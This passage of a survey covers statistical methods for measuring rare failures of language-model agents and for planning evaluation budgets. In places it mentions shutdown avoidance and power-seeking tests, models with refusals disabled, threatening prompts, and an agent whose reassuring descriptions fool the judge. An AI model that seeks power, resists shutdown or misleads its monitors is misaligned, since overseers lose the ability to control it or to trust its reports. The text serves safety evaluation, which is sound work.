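*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physical simulations and doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. The original model starts many replies at once and pauses after a few tokens. The method groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some replies in the small groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the large groups that seem less likely to.

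Each reply has a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same when the method copies or drops replies. If a reply with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001. The model then continues each copy separately, and the process repeats. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished replies that count as failures. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how the method groups the replies, but bad groups make it less precise than plain sampling.

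They tested this with a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about 12 times in a million. Grouping unfinished stories at random was 0.18 times as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping them by their toxicity so far was 0.38 times as efficient. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity later, and was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling.

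This is a small gain, and the averaged results look more accurate than a single estimate would be. The average of 40 estimates from the best version was within about 4% of the reference rate, but each estimate used 14,336 samples and had a standard deviation of 20 in a million, which is larger than the rate itself.

They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on three categories of harmful request, with a budget of 1,024 samples per estimate. The ordinary compliance rates were 0.25%, 2.6% and 3.8%, which are closer to the rates that matter when comparing two agents. At 2.6%, the weighted ensemble estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for 1,024 plain samples. At 3.8%, the figures were 0.76 and 0.60. The method seemed clearly more precise only at 0.25%, where the figures were 0.07 and 0.16. Five repetitions are too few to measure these standard deviations well,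 but there is no sign of an advantage at rates of a few per cent.

Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on the same requests. Its average estimates were 31% too low for the category with a reference rate of 2.6%, 44% too low for the one at 3.8%, and more than double the reference rate for the one at 0.25%. In the two more common categories, the unsafe model failed less often than the original, so the elicitation had not worked. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and better tuning might have improved the competitor's results.

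Another advantage of weighted ensemble sampling is that its samples can remain useful if the definition of failure changes. In a test with a different story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 per million. Using the old samples, one version of their method estimated the new rate as 285 per million. Angell and colleagues' method gave 121 because its samples concentrated on the original kind of failure. This could matter to evaluators of agents, who often revise what counts as a failure after reading transcripts.

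For an agent, the method would have to copy the environment along with the unfinished run, including any files and databases the agent has changed. This is possible in a simulated environment but not on a live system. The method would also need some early sign of which runs are likely to fail, though it wouldn't need token probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested it only on single texts.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

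*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) introduces Logit Path Extrapolation, which extrapolates the rate instead of weighting individual runs. The paper uses two models, Qwen 3 4B and a version of it whose tendency to refuse had been largely disabled. At each token, the method mixes the two models' scores (logits) in proportions α and 1 − α, so α = 1 gives the original model and α = 0 gives the less safe one.

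The method starts near the original model and moves towards the less safe one in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies at each step, until the mixture complies with a harmful request at least half the time. It then works back towards the original, sampling between 13 and 100 replies at each step, until a step produces no compliant replies. When the compliance rate was below about 50%, its logarithm was roughly a straight line in α. The method fits that line and extends it to α = 1.

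Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. They had already sampled 100,000 replies to each request, so they knew which ones ever produced compliance. The method separated the requests that did from the rest as well as plain sampling, with up to 30 times fewer samples. It also outperformed importance sampling, although their version sampled directly from the less safe model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

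They measured how well the estimates ranked the requests, and multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. The result supports using the method to find which requests carry a rare risk, but doesn't show that it can measure a rate to within a factor of 1.4.

Extrapolation can also be less precise than plain sampling when the ordinary rate is moderate, even if the line is exactly right. Suppose an evaluator measures rates of 40% at α = 0.6 and 20% at α = 0.8, with 100 runs at each. Extending the line gives 10% at α = 1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23%. The interval is wide partly because the error in the second measurement is doubled in the result, since the line extends as far past the second point as the two points are apart. Running the original model 200 times would give an interval of about 6% to 15%, and extrapolation would need roughly four times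 as many runs to match this.

For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the comparison reverses, since 200 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no failures. But the extrapolation must then reach much further, and a slight bend in the line can change the answer by a large factor. Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is something they observed and that it may not hold in other settings.

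The paper suggests applying the method to whole conversations or testing procedures, in which each attempt passes or fails, but reports no such test. Comparing two versions of an agent would also require a less safe variant of each version and a separate extrapolation line for each. When the prompt applies pressure, there may be no natural scale to extrapolate along, because two threats are not necessarily twice as strong as one.

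### Extrapolating across queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small number of test queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be when a model receives many more. They don't convert an elicited rate to an ordinary one, because they assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use.

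For each test query, the method estimates the probability p that the model responds in the unwanted way and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed, even if the test had only 1,000 queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 at least 1%. The negative logarithm of the probability falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third for each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

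Jones and colleagues tested this mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query probability. Across all combinations of test size, number of queries and model, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

They also tested misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and measured how likely each made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the worse of two answers to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between 10% and 5%, and by 14 points when no instructions in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%. Jones and colleagues also caution that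 multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that random variation in the highest scores usually makes the fitted line too steep, so the forecast tends to be too high, which is the safer error. But the forecast can be much too low if the scores rise faster than the line, or if the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query.

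They found such errors with real prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

An evaluator who misses a rare kind of query gets an estimate that is too low and has no data that would reveal the mistake. Importance sampling has the same problem when it misses a rare kind of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can fix this if a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose training the model to make its failures more predictable.

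One of their experiments used a multi-step agent, not a language model, that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. Their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. This makes the modified agent easier to forecast but doesn't give the original agent's failure rate.

### Dividing an agent's task into steps

Evaluators have tried related methods on language-model agents in tests of dangerous capabilities, where the rare event is the agent completing a difficult task. The milestone method divides the task into stages. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier ones already complete, and multiplies the success rates. If a task has three stages and the agent completes each 20% of the time, the estimated success rate is 0.8%. At that rate, an evaluator using plain sampling would need 125 complete runs, on average, to see one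 success.

In the expert best-of-N method, a human expert chooses among several actions that the agent proposes, and the evaluator then lowers the estimated success rate to allow for this help. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that this method and the milestone method both reduce the variance of the estimate but introduce bias. The milestone method underestimated the agents' true success rates on many realistic tasks. The expert method underestimated them on every task, and by more, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to a flaw in how it corrects for the expert's help.

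Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can underestimate the overall rate when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a hidden factor determines at the start whether the agent will succeed at everything or at nothing. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, each of two stages has a 10% success rate when tested separately, so the milestone method gives 1% instead of the true 10%. Misbehaviour could follow the same pattern, since an agent that has decided to look for a password may already be likely to use it.

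The agent may also behave differently when it starts from a state the evaluator prepared than when it reaches that point by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues base their guarantees on the assumption that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in actual use, and stress that the test doesn't check this assumption.

Their calculations also show how much a claim about risk depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of a task's four stages. If every failure sends it back to the first stage, these results can support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts.

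For a success rate of 10%, milestones save few runs even without bias. Three stages with success rates of 46% each give an overall rate of 10%, and the variance of the estimate is slightly higher than with the same number of complete runs. The stage runs are shorter, which saves computing time, but the evaluator has to prepare the starting states. Running the whole task is a simpler way to find out whether a fix has lowered the rate from 10% to 5%, and the answer doesn't depend on the stages being independent.

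## How should a fixed budget of runs be spent?

If the claim is about ordinary use and the agent fails there about one time in ten, the evaluator should usually spend the whole budget on ordinary runs. Elicited runs are more useful when the question is whether a fix has any effect, or when ordinary failures are too rare to measure.

### Three ways to spend 600 runs

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 600 unpaired runs and expects a fix to lower the failure rate from 10% to 5%. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes 864 runs. The evaluator also has a prompt that raises the unfixed agent's failure rate to 40%. If the odds ratio stays the same, the fixed agent fails in 24% of runs with that prompt. The table gives the power of three plans, each with arms of equal size.

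| Plan | Power under elicitation | Power in the ordinary condition |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 runs in the ordinary condition | no test | 65% |
| 260 elicited runs and 340 ordinary ones | 80% | 42% |
| All 600 runs under elicitation | 99% | no test |

The split plan has 80% power under elicitation only if the fix has the same odds ratio there as in the ordinary condition. If the fix lowers the elicited failure rate only from 40% to 35%, the 260 elicited runs have 13% power. The evaluator has then given up a third of the power in the ordinary condition for very little chance of detecting the change under elicitation.

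Pairing the 600 ordinary runs by scenario can help more. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the scenarios produce all the failures, pairing would raise power from 65% to about 79%. The control arm's results vary more, but giving it more of the runs raises power by only one point, even at the best split of 58% to 42%.

The ordinary condition is a poor choice for rarer failures. If the fix halves a 1% failure rate, 600 ordinary runs have only an 11% chance of detecting the reduction.

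### What each plan lets the evaluator claim

If all the runs are in the ordinary condition, a significant result supports the claim that the fix lowered the failure rate in ordinary use, at least in the scenarios tested. The 95% interval for the reduction in the failure rate would extend about 4.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. A fix that halves the rate would produce no significant result in 35% of such experiments, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the fix doesn't work.

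With all the runs under elicitation, the evaluator can claim only that the fix reduces failures under that particular pressure.

The split plan supports a separate claim for each condition. If the fix halves the ordinary failure rate and has the same odds ratio under elicitation, both tests will be significant in 34% of experiments. The most common outcome, at 46%, is a significant fall under elicitation and an inconclusive result in the ordinary condition. The evaluator can then say that the fix works under elicitation, and report the ordinary estimate with its interval of about 5.6 points either side. That interval will often rule out a large increase in the ordinary failure rate.

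If the fix works in the elicited runs and the ordinary result is consistent with that, the two results together slightly favour the hypothesis that the fix does nothing in ordinary use. This pattern occurs in 76% of experiments if that hypothesis is true, and less often if the fix also works in ordinary use.

### Why the split can't check its own assumption

An evaluator might want to use the ordinary runs to check whether the odds ratio is the same in both conditions. To do this, the evaluator subtracts one condition's log odds ratio from the other's. The variance of a log odds ratio is the sum, over the two arms, of 1/[n × p(1 − p)]. It is 0.074 with 130 runs per arm under elicitation, and 0.189 with 170 runs per arm in the ordinary condition. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two variances, or 0.51, so the 95% interval extends about 1.0 on either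 side of the estimate.

The fix's whole effect is only 0.75 on this scale, so even if the two measured odds ratios were identical, the interval would include the possibility that the fix works fully under elicitation and not at all in ordinary use. The evaluator would need about 1,700 runs, divided in the same proportions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that extreme case. Detecting that the fix loses half its effect would take several times as many.

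An evaluator who assumes a constant odds ratio can pool the two conditions, which gives the split plan about 90% power. This is legitimate if the evaluator states the assumption.

### What a run costs

Budgets are usually set in money, and prices per run vary by a factor of more than a thousand. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. At that price, 600 runs would cost about $1,100. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% would cost $1,600, and a fall from 10% to 8% would cost $11,800 to detect.

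Three papers give more recent figures. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running recent models on software benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard in June 2026. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gives costs for 75 healthcare tasks, and *CFAgentBench* (2026) gives costs for tasks in construction finance. Dividing these costs by the number of runs gives the following prices per run.

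| Task and model | Cost per run | Cost of 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Construction finance, Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.29 | $170 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 | $1.52 | $910 |
| Healthcare, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.82 | $1,090 |
| Healthcare, Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.72 | $2,830 |
| Commit0 (another software benchmark), Claude 5 | $12.48 | $7,490 |

The construction-finance figure is an estimate based on list prices and another model's token count, and a model that reasons at length would cost more. Open-weight models did the same tasks for at most 1.5 cents per run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper at about $400.

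Grading by a judge model can add a lot to these prices, and the healthcare figures exclude it. For the paper-replication benchmark, Hugging Face reports that grading cost $66 per paper with a small judge model and would cost about $830 with a larger one, which is twice the price of the run.

The scaffold, the software around the model, also affects the price. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that scored 40% cost $1,577 and another that scored 42% cost $171. However, an evaluator who switches to a cheaper scaffold is testing a different agent, so they should save money this way only if the developer will also use that scaffold.

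Elicited runs may cost more than ordinary ones, because a sequence of threatening messages makes the run longer. If the odds ratio stays the same, raising the failure rate from 10% to 40% cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of 3.3, so elicitation saves money only if an elicited run costs less than 3.3 times as much as an ordinary one.

Shi and colleagues stop a run once a small classifier can predict its result. On SWE-bench Verified this eliminated 26% of the agents' steps and changed each agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points. That error is small for a benchmark score but large when the expected difference is 5 points. Their classifiers also predict task success rather than misbehaviour, which might come late in a run that looked harmless, and stopping early would hide it. Stopping a run as soon as the judge has detected a failure is safe, but it saves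 little when 90% of runs have no failure.

### From the pilot to the comparison

Before running anything, the evaluator should decide on the smallest change that matters to the decision the test will inform. If the developer would adopt the fix only if it at least halves the failure rate, the test should be able to detect a halving. With 600 ordinary runs, the smallest fall that the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is from 10% to about 4.2%. Halving the rate would bring it only to 5%, so the budget is slightly too small. The evaluator can then pair the runs, find more money or accept lower power.

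The next step is a pilot to check whether the agent can complete the task, whether the judge's labels make sense and how often each level of elicitation produces failures. A pilot with 20 runs at each of three levels would take 60 of the 600 runs. Using the remaining 540 in the ordinary condition reduces power from 65% to 60%, a modest loss in exchange for finding a broken scenario early.

The evaluator then fixes the elicitation levels, the judge and the number of runs, and leaves the pilot runs out of the comparison to avoid selection bias. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, followed this rule and used all previously examined cases only for diagnosis. It fixed the new dataset, the scoring rules and the stopping criteria before the formal test, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept all failed attempts in the record.

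A written plan lets others check that this happened. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that agent experiments need it more than most research because researchers have many defensible choices to make and can easily try each one. To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a bias towards a number they have just seen, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The versions differed, for example, in the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

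Vaccaro's template has researchers report the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the judge's instructions, the rules for excluding malformed answers, and the number of prompts they tried in the pilot. Trying fifteen prompts is normal when designing an experiment, but readers need to know about it to judge the result.

Researchers who commit to a plan in advance can still correct mistakes, as long as they report what they changed. Järviniemi and colleagues preregistered their study of 23 models and then departed from the plan in several ways. For example, they dropped three models after realising how expensive they were, and changed the baseline for one of their measures. They list the changes in an appendix, so readers can judge whether these could have affected the conclusions. For a routine test inside a company, a dated plan that nobody edits afterwards would provide much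 of the same benefit.

The evaluator should randomize the order of runs across arms and conditions. If all the control runs happen on Monday and all the treatment runs on Wednesday, a provider's model update on Tuesday can create or hide an effect. Random order spreads the effects of model updates, server load and changes to live websites across both arms.

An evaluator who uses elicitation should still test both versions of the agent under ordinary conditions, even if only with a small share of the runs. Without those runs, the evaluator has no direct evidence about ordinary use and may miss a new problem that the fix introduces there.

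Finally, the evaluator should report the number of runs and failures at every level of elicitation tried, including levels that produced no failures and those used only in the pilot. Readers would interpret a fall from 40% to 24% differently if they knew that the same fix had no visible effect at four other levels.

### Planning with an uncertain pilot rate

Pilots are small, so they give only a rough idea of the failure rate. In an example from *evalpower*, four failures in 16 runs give an exact 95% interval of 7% to 52%. Even five failures in 50 runs give an interval of 3% to 22%. Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 180 runs per arm at the top of that interval and about 1,400 at the bottom.

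The plan with 600 ordinary runs has 65% power if the true ordinary rate is 10%, but 49% if it is 7% and 83% if it is 15%. Because the true rate may be below the pilot's rate, planning for a somewhat lower rate is safer.

A rough pilot is enough under elicitation, because the number of runs needed depends less on the exact failure rate. Eight failures in 20 pilot runs give a confidence interval of 19% to 64%, but if the odds ratio is constant, the required number falls only from about 235 to 112 runs per arm across that range.

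The evaluator can also adjust the plan partway through by counting the failures in both arms combined, without finding out how they divide between the arms, and adding runs if there are fewer failures than expected. The combined count gives little information about whether the fix works, so adding runs on this basis barely affects the rate of false positives. Looking at the arms separately partway through requires the stricter rules for sequential tests.

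### Allowing for a judge that makes mistakes

These figures assume that the judge labels every run correctly. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and correctly passes 97% of clean runs. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will report a failure in 0.9p + 0.03(1 − p) of the runs. True rates of 10% and 5% become measured rates of 11.7% and 7.4%. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.35 and the noise increases, so each arm needs about 711 runs instead of 432.

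False alarms cause more of this increase than missed failures. The experiment would need 484 runs per arm with a judge that missed 10% of failures but never raised a false alarm, and 611 with one that caught every failure but flagged 3% of clean runs. Clean runs greatly outnumber failures, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong labels. After the fix, 39% of the runs the judge flags would be false alarms.

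One remedy for false alarms is to have people read every flagged run without knowing which arm it came from. If they reject all the false alarms, 484 runs per arm are enough, and they have to read only about 92 transcripts.

The same judge increases the required number of runs by less under elicitation, because real failures make up a larger share of the flagged runs. With this judge, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 24% takes 169 runs per arm instead of 130.

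If the evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong, it is possible to correct the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula from medical testing, which for failures becomes

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

A measured rate of 11.7% gives a corrected rate of (0.117 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 10%. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost power, because it enlarges the noise and the difference by the same factor.

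The formula also requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both arms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies differences between models as the main danger of using one set of error rates for all of them. Suppose a fix prevents no failures but teaches the agent to describe its actions more reassuringly, so the judge now catches only 60% of failures. The corrected failure rate then appears to fall from 10% to 6.6%.

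To find out how often the judge is wrong, people have to label a sample of runs, which is also difficult when failures are rare. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which 2% of an agent's outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so a single missed defect changes the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. An alternative is to sample 40 defective and 40 non-defective outputs, then weight each group by how common it is. Even then, a judge that catches 36 of the 40 defects could have a true detection rate anywhere from 77% to 96%.

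Elicited runs are a convenient source of failures for calibrating the judge. But the judge may recognise a blunt violation under heavy pressure more easily than a subtle one in ordinary use, so some of the calibration examples should be failures from ordinary use.

### Making several comparisons

An evaluator who tests ten useless fixes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to at most 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each test must reach the 0.5% level, so 2.81 replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula. This raises the number of runs per arm by a factor of 1.7, from 432 to about 732.

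*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a system for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, recommends the Holm–Bonferroni method, which gives the same protection and is never less powerful. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The method helps most when several of the fixes work.

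The adjustments for making ten comparisons and for using the imperfect judge multiply, so each comparison takes about 1,206 runs per arm, or about $4,400 in total at $1.84 per run.

An evaluator can avoid most of this penalty by naming one primary comparison in the plan and treating the rest as exploratory. The split plan needs a correction only if a significant fall in either condition would count as success. Testing each condition at the 2.5% level lowers the power from 80% to 71% under elicitation and from 42% to 31% in the ordinary condition. If the evaluator claims success only when both tests are significant, no correction is needed, but the chance of success is 34%.

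### Looking at the results before the end

Checking results as they arrive and stopping once they are significant can save runs, but it raises the false positive rate unless the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. Suppose a fix does nothing, and the evaluator applies an ordinary 5% test after each fifth of the runs. The chance that at least one of the five tests is significant is about 14%, and with ten equally spaced tests it is about 19%. The measured difference fluctuates as data accumulate, and an evaluator who stops at the first significant result stops when chance has made that difference unusually large. With an unlimited number of runs and tests, a significant result is certain to appear eventually, even if the fix does nothing.

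In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test that lets an evaluator check the results after every run. Suppose the evaluator knows that the old agent fails in 10% of runs and wants to know whether the new one fails in only 5%. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed results if the rate is 5%, divided by their probability if it is 10%. The ratio starts at 1. A clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. A failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or one-half, so one failure cancels the effect of about 13 clean runs.

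The evaluator stops and concludes that the rate has fallen when the likelihood ratio reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16, and stops and concludes that it hasn't when the ratio drops to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. These limits give approximately 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If there are no failures, the test ends after 52 runs with the conclusion that the rate has fallen. If there are three failures in the first 12 runs, it ends by run 12 with the conclusion that the rate hasn't fallen.

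When the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.0167 per run. When the test stops, the logarithm averages 0.8 × ln 16 + 0.2 × ln 0.21, or about 1.91. The test therefore takes an average of about 1.91 / 0.0167, or 114 runs, compared with 183 for a one-sided test with a fixed number of runs. If the rate is still 10%, the test takes about 65 runs on average.

These are averages, and by a rough approximation one test in five will still be unfinished after 183 runs when the true rate is 5%. Tests also take longer when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, averaging about 135 runs at 6%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to test language models, notes that the savings from sequential methods depend on how difficult the comparison is. The budget should therefore allow for a long test, with a maximum number of runs set in advance.

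Bhardwaj applies Wald's test to agents and reports that it reduced the number of runs by 78% in experiments with three kinds of task. The paper's worked example understates the average number of runs for an agent whose pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. It gives 34, but the paper's own formula gives about 54.

Wald's ratio is also the simplest case of testing by betting, which many recent methods use. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 10%. Each run multiplies the gambler's wealth by one of the factors above, 1.056 for a clean run and 0.5 for a failure. If the rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. An evaluator who rejects the hypothesis only when the wealth reaches $20 therefore has a false-positive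 rate of at most 5%, however often they check the results and whatever their reason for stopping.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked this in a simulation of 8,000 series, each with 500 runs of an agent exactly at the limit of acceptable reliability. Across six sizes of bet, the highest rate of false certification was 4.7%. One simulated agent in the paper passed the test at its 14th run and then failed 340 times in a row, but remained certified, because the guarantee covers the chance of ever reaching the threshold and later failures don't revoke it. If an agent may change after release, the evaluator has to start a new test.

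For two arms, a simpler option is to check the results at a few planned points. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend group sequential tests, which medical researchers use to end trials early. Their version, introduced by Stuart Pocock, applies the same stricter threshold at every check. With one check halfway and one at the end, the measured difference has to be 2.18 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. For a fall from 10% to 5%, this test takes at most 480 runs per arm and about 368 on average, compared with 432 for the fixed test. If the fix does nothing, the average is about 472, or 40 more than the fixed test.

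A futility rule can reduce the number of runs by stopping the evaluation when the results so far make a worthwhile improvement unlikely. Arviv and colleagues also suggest stopping when the confidence interval is narrow enough for the decision. On a collection of tests for models that process images and text, stopping at an interval of ±2.5 points cut the amount of testing by 80%, but that was relative to very large fixed benchmarks. For an agent that fails in 10% of runs, an interval that narrow still takes about 550 runs, before any allowance for repeated checks.

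Sequential methods can also reduce human labelling. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, start with a judge's assessment of both versions of a model on every prompt. People then label one prompt at a time, and a betting test combines their labels with the judge's predictions. Labelling continues until the test shows whether the update made the model better or worse by more than a set tolerance, or did neither. The probability of a wrong decision stays below the chosen level no matter when labelling stops.

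Concentrating labels on the prompts where the judge is unsure makes the test vulnerable to the judge's confident mistakes. If people rarely label the prompts where the judge is confident, one mistake there would count so heavily that the test's bets must stay small throughout. In the experiments, a standard method that labels mostly uncertain cases needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues therefore have people label each prompt often enough to limit the effect of a mistake there.

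They tested this method on question answering, where getting answers from both versions is cheap and human labels are expensive. An agent evaluator would first have to do all the runs, so the method would reduce the number of labels needed but not the number of runs. It suits an evaluator whose main expense is people reading long transcripts.
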